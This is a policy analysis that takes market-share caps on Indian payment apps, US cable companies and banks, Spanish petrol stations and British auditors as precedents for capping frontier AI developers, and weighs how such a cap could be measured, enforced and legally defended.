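Governments have rarely limited how much of a market one company may serve, and most of the limits they tried let companies keep their existing customers. India capped payment apps, the United States capped cable companies and banks, and Spain capped petrol station networks. Britain considered a cap on its largest audit firms but chose other remedies. These cases are evidence about whether a cap on AI developers could be enforced, but not about whether it would make AI safer, because none of them measures catastrophic risk.

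### India's limit on payment apps

People in India use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) to send money between bank accounts by phone. The largest UPI apps are PhonePe, owned by Walmart, and Google Pay. In November 2020 the system's operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), limited each app to 30 percent of all UPI payments. Banks' own apps are exempt, according to Deccan Chronicle.

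India's cap on UPI payment apps is the closest precedent for a cap on frontier developers, because it covers customers that an app wins by itself as well as those it buys. Its stated purpose was also a kind of safety. NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020) justify the limit by "the risks in the UPI ecosystem", without specifying them.

NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) defines an app's share as the number of payments its users made over the previous three months, divided by all UPI payments in those months. NPCI warns an app when it reaches 25 percent, and above 27 percent the app must show what it is doing to stay under the 30 percent limit. An app that exceeds the limit must stop signing up new users, but existing users can keep paying, even if they change phones. NPCI can also grant an exemption, normally for up to six months,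 that lets the app accept up to half of the people who apply.

No large app has had to send it. Apps already over the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. That December, NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) gave them two more years, citing UPI's growth potential and the need for other apps to reach more people. In December 2024, NPCI extended the deadline again, to 31 December 2026. A third postponement is likely but probably shorter, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026), though NPCI had not decided by 30 November.

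Both apps have lost some of their share anyway.

| App | Share in October 2024 | Share in October 2026 | Time to reach 30% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% | Almost 12 years |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% | About 8 months |

Business Standard attributes the decline to gains by smaller rivals. The threat of the cap may have contributed, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

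Enforcing the cap would speed up the decline, though perhaps not by much. If PhonePe stopped accepting new users but kept all its existing ones, and everyone made the same number of payments, its share would fall to 30 percent only after the total number of UPI users had grown by half. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says UPI has 450 million users, so other apps would first have to sign up about 225 million new ones.

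Smaller apps also lack money. Merchants currently pay no fee on UPI payments, and bringing back a fee was supposed to give these apps income to spend on winning customers. VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reported in October that a fee on large payments would be delayed. The fee still hadn't been introduced at the end of November, which made the decision about the cap harder.

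Until the end of 2024, NPCI itself held back a potential rival to the leading payment apps by letting Meta's WhatsApp Pay add UPI users only in stages (NPCI, *WhatsApp Pay Can Now Extend UPI Services To All Users in India*, 2024). A government that capped AI developers' market shares could make the same mistake if it also made it hard for smaller developers to get chips or licences.

PhonePe disputes the need for a cap. Nigam argues that its size doesn't deter investors or new apps, and his co-founder Rahul Chari calls systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" because customers can easily switch apps. That argument is stronger for payments than for AI, because every UPI app gives access to the same bank accounts, whereas a business that has built its software around one AI model may need weeks of testing before it can rely on another. Even in India, switching apps wouldn't help if the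 central system that handles most UPI payments failed, and neither would spreading customers over more apps.

### The American cable cap in court

In 1992 the US Congress worried that a large cable company could keep new television channels from reaching viewers, so it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to limit the companies' size. In 1993 the FCC set the limit at 30 percent of subscribers, but it suspended enforcement until 2000 because a lower court had found the underlying law unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed the lower court's decision but then rejected the 30 percent limit twice.

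The D.C. Circuit first rejected the FCC's 30 percent cap in *Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001). The FCC had calculated that a new channel needed about 20 percent of the country's subscribers to survive. It expected a channel to reach only half the subscribers of the companies that carried it, so those companies had to serve at least 40 percent of the market. For the channel to survive even if the two largest companies both refused it, those two could serve no more than 60 percent between them, or 30 percent each.

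The D.C. Circuit pointed out that if only one company refused to carry a channel, the same calculation would allow that company 60 percent of the market. The FCC had no evidence that companies would conspire to reject a channel, and the law didn't authorise the FCC to guard against two companies rejecting one independently.

The FCC then recalculated the limit and again arrived at 30 percent. It now assumed that only one company would refuse to carry a channel, but that the channel would reach just 27 percent of the subscribers of companies that did carry it. The channel therefore needed access to about 70 percent of the market, which left 30 percent for the largest company. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the D.C. Circuit struck down the limit as "arbitrary and capricious". The FCC had largely ignored competition from satellite television, which by then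 served a third of subscribers, although the court had told it in 2001 to take satellite into account. The FCC said this competition was difficult to measure, but the judges did not accept that as a reason to leave it out.

The FCC's 30 percent cap on a cable company's market share probably changed little while it lasted. Comcast, the largest cable company, had 26 percent of subscribers when it won its case against the cap, according to ABC News' *Court rejects FCC cable ownership limit of 30% market share* (2009). The version the court reviewed in 2001 didn't count customers whom a company gained by laying new cable in competition with an existing operator, so it mainly restricted mergers. Comcast told the court that it would have pursued one acquisition further without the cap. The number of channels grew about fivefold after 1992, but that growth can't be attributed to the cap because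 satellite television was growing at the same time.

An American regulator that capped AI developers at 30 percent would have to justify that number. Suppose it wanted to limit simultaneous failures, and the economy could cope with losing up to 40 percent of its AI services at once. The right cap would be 40 percent if models fail one at a time, but 20 percent if two tend to fail together. The FCC lost in 2001 partly because it assumed the equivalent of the second case without evidence. An AI regulator would have some evidence, since models from different companies share many errors on tests, but it would still have to show that they fail together in real use.

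Developers could also object on free speech grounds. Cable companies choose which channels to carry, so American courts treat a limit on their audience as a limit on speech. The government must show that the limit serves an important purpose and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The FCC failed this test in 2001. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit didn't decide the constitutional question, but cited the burden on speech as one reason not to leave the cap in place while the FCC tried again. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model's answers are its developer's speech.

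A cap written into a statute would be somewhat safer from legal challenge than one set by an agency. Courts can overturn an agency's rule because the agency explained it badly, but they can't overturn an act of Congress for that reason, and the D.C. Circuit said it defers to Congress's predictions. However, a number in a statute is hard to update, and the AI market changes faster than the television market did. Satellite television took about 15 years to go from almost nothing to a third of the American market, while Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within months.

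### Banks that can grow but not buy

Since 1994, American law has barred a bank from buying one in another state if together they would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. In 2010 Congress added a similar limit on mergers between large financial companies, based on their liabilities. Neither law restricts a bank that grows by attracting customers.

JPMorgan Chase holds more than 10 percent of deposits and is free to accept more. In 2023 regulators let it buy another bank, First Republic, because the limit exempts failing banks. There seems to be no good estimate of how the limit has affected banks' safety.

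This kind of rule has lasted for three decades, probably because it never forces a bank to turn away a depositor. It would do little in frontier AI, where the leaders have grown mainly by winning customers. But the exception for failing banks is relevant to any cap. If developer D in the example market were about to close, its customers would need a new supplier quickly, and the developers with enough spare chips might be A and B, which are already at the cap. The government would face pressure to suspend the cap just as the market was becoming more concentrated.

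### Spanish petrol stations

Spain's state fuel monopoly ended in 1992, and its network passed to several companies, with the largest part going to Repsol and Cepsa. In 2000 the government barred any wholesaler with over 30 percent of the country's stations, including Repsol, from adding more for five years. Cepsa, which had between 15 and 30 percent, could not add any for three years.

In 2013 Spain introduced a 30 percent limit on a fuel wholesaler's market share in each province. A wholesaler above the limit may not open stations there or sign new exclusive supply contracts with independent ones. It may renew existing contracts, even if that keeps it over the limit, according to the official gazette, BOE (2024). The law at first measured share by the number of stations, according to BOE (2013), and now uses the previous year's sales. The change can put a wholesaler with busy stations over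 the limit. One with 28 percent of stations would be under the old limit, but if each of its stations sold 20 percent more fuel than a rival's station, it would have about 32 percent of sales.

*Do classes of gas stations contribute differently to fuel prices?* (Balaguer and Ripollés, 2019) gives the number of stations of each kind in the years around this reform. The percentages are shares of the national total.

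| Brand | Stations in 2010 | Stations in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Repsol | 3,600 (35%) | 3,501 (31%) |
| Cepsa | 1,483 (14%) | 1,518 (14%) |
| Low-cost brands | 285 (3%) | 584 (5%) |
| Others | 4,870 (48%) | 5,585 (50%) |
| Total | 10,238 | 11,188 |

Repsol closed few stations. More than four-fifths of the fall in its share came from growth in the number of other companies' stations. This is how a freeze on growth should work, but Repsol's share took six years to fall four percentage points, and the government was also making it easier to open stations in those years.

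Balaguer and Ripollés examined more than ten million price observations and found that a station tied to one of the dominant companies raises prices at its neighbours, while a low-cost station lowers them. A rule that replaces dominant companies' stations with low-cost ones should therefore make fuel cheaper. Spain's competition authority, CNMC (2019), estimated that new automatic stations saved consumers in the Madrid region €15 million to €24 million from 2012 to 2016.

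These effects come from which firms enter the market, and neither study estimates how much of that entry the cap caused. Balaguer and Ripollés cite another study that found the 2013 reforms had only a limited effect on stations' profit margins. In late 2018, diesel before tax still cost about 10 percent more in Spain than in France and 12 percent more than in Germany. The authority is now reconsidering the provincial limit and asked for comments on it in February 2026 (CNMC, *Consulta pública sobre la limitación al aumento de la red de estaciones*, 2026).

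A Spanish driver who switches to a low-cost station gets much the same fuel, because the law sets its basic composition. No law sets a similar standard for AI models' safeguards, so if a cap made AI cheaper the way low-cost stations made fuel cheaper, it could also make AI less safe.

### Why Britain didn't cap its auditors

In Britain, the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audited 97 percent of the 350 largest listed companies in 2018. That January, the construction company Carillion collapsed less than a year after KPMG had approved its accounts. The Competition and Markets Authority then studied the market and considered limiting how many of these audits the Big Four could hold.

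Poor audits, like unsafe AI, can harm people who didn't choose the provider. A company chooses and pays its own auditor, but investors bear much of the loss if the audit is poor, and they may not discover the problem for years. Clients that leave a capped audit firm might therefore not choose the most careful replacement.

In 2019 the CMA recommended joint audits instead of a cap. Two firms, at least one from outside the Big Four, would share responsibility for each large company's accounts. Smaller firms would gain experience without taking on a whole audit at once, and each firm would check the other's work. The CMA feared that under a cap the Big Four would compete less for clients and might give up the riskiest ones, leaving the hardest audits to the firms with the least experience. Not all the smaller firms were eager to expand. Grant Thornton had announced in 2018 that it would stop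 bidding for the largest companies' audits.

In 2021 the government proposed a milder version, in which a smaller firm would do part of the audit, and kept a market share cap in reserve in case that failed. By the end of 2025, Parliament had passed neither. The CMA's other main recommendation, to separate the Big Four's audit work from their consulting, made more progress because the accounting regulator got the firms to run their audit practices separately without a new law.

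The CMA's worry about risky clients also applies to frontier AI. A capped developer could choose which customers to drop, and it would save the most money by dropping those that are expensive to screen and monitor. A laboratory that wants help with dangerous viruses needs much closer checks than a company that wants help with its marketing. If the capped developer had the best safeguards, the customers it dropped first might be the ones who most needed that protection. A regulator could require it to keep a representative mix of customers, but would then have to decide which customers count as risky.

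A government could also apply the idea behind joint audits to AI without capping any developer's market share. It could require hospitals or power companies that use one developer's model to check its work with another developer's model. That would target the customers whose failures matter most, though it would help less if both models made the same mistakes.

### How an AI cap could count customers

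Market shares are easier to measure under India's cap than they would be under an AI cap. NPCI runs the system that handles most UPI payments, so it can count them itself, and payment companies report the rest every month. No organisation sees every question people ask AI models. A regulator would depend on reports from developers, cloud companies and resellers, and it couldn't count the use of open-weight models that customers run themselves.

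An AI regulator could still copy two of NPCI's rules. NPCI adds up all the payments an app handles through different banks, so an app can't stay under the limit by dividing its business among them. It also assigns each payment only to the app the payer used. The regulator could likewise assign each answer to the developer whose model produced it, whatever brand the customer saw, so a developer couldn't comply by licensing its model to smaller companies.

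A cap on a developer's overall market share can miss concentration within a sector, such as one small developer supplying every hospital in a country. Separate limits for hospitals, banks and the armed forces, like Spain's limits for each province, would prevent this, but regulators would have to define each market and keep the definitions up to date.

### What to do with customers above the limit

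India and Spain both chose to stop a company's growth and let it keep the customers it had. The same approach in frontier AI would avoid a sudden shift to less careful suppliers, and it could work faster than in India. If developer A has 45 percent of the market and its sales stay the same, its share falls to 30 percent once the market has grown by half. If the market grew as fast as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic did between January and August 2026, A would be under a 30 percent limit in less than three months.

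But much of that growth may come from existing customers giving more work to AI. If everyone's use doubles and nobody new signs up, A still has 45 percent. A freeze on new customers would then do nothing, and the regulator would have to limit existing customers' use of A, which would be far less popular. Companies that saw a freeze coming could also open accounts with A in advance, increasing the demand the cap was supposed to move elsewhere.

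A freeze would also treat customers unequally. A hospital that signed up before the freeze could keep the safest model, while one that applied a week later would have to use another.

### Whether a late cap can be enforced

NPCI announced its limit when its two main targets were already popular, and six years later it still hasn't made them comply. ChatGPT is only four years old. By the time a similar grace period for AI ended, the developer that lawmakers wanted to limit might no longer be the leader, and the race that the cap was meant to slow might be over.

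Repeated postponements also weaken a cap before it takes effect, because companies learn not to expect it. In the earlier calculation based on Gan's model, sales have to make up twice as large a share of the value at stake if developers think the cap has only a 50% chance of lasting. Developers who looked at India's record might well put the chance lower.

It would be easier to set a cap before any developer exceeds it. The American cable limit never required Comcast to lose a subscriber, although that also meant it did little. In frontier AI, it may already be too late to set a 30 percent cap this way, since Anthropic very likely has more than 30 percent of revenue and OpenAI has more than 30 percent of visits to chatbot websites.

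A government could instead start with a higher limit and lower it on a schedule set by law, for example from 45 percent to 40, 35 and 30 over three years. A developer with 45 percent could comply without reducing its sales as long as the market grew by at least 17 percent a year. Each step would be small enough to enforce without cutting off millions of users at once. But if the market grew no faster than that, the developer's sales could barely grow for three years. The developer would also have three years to persuade lawmakers to change the schedule.
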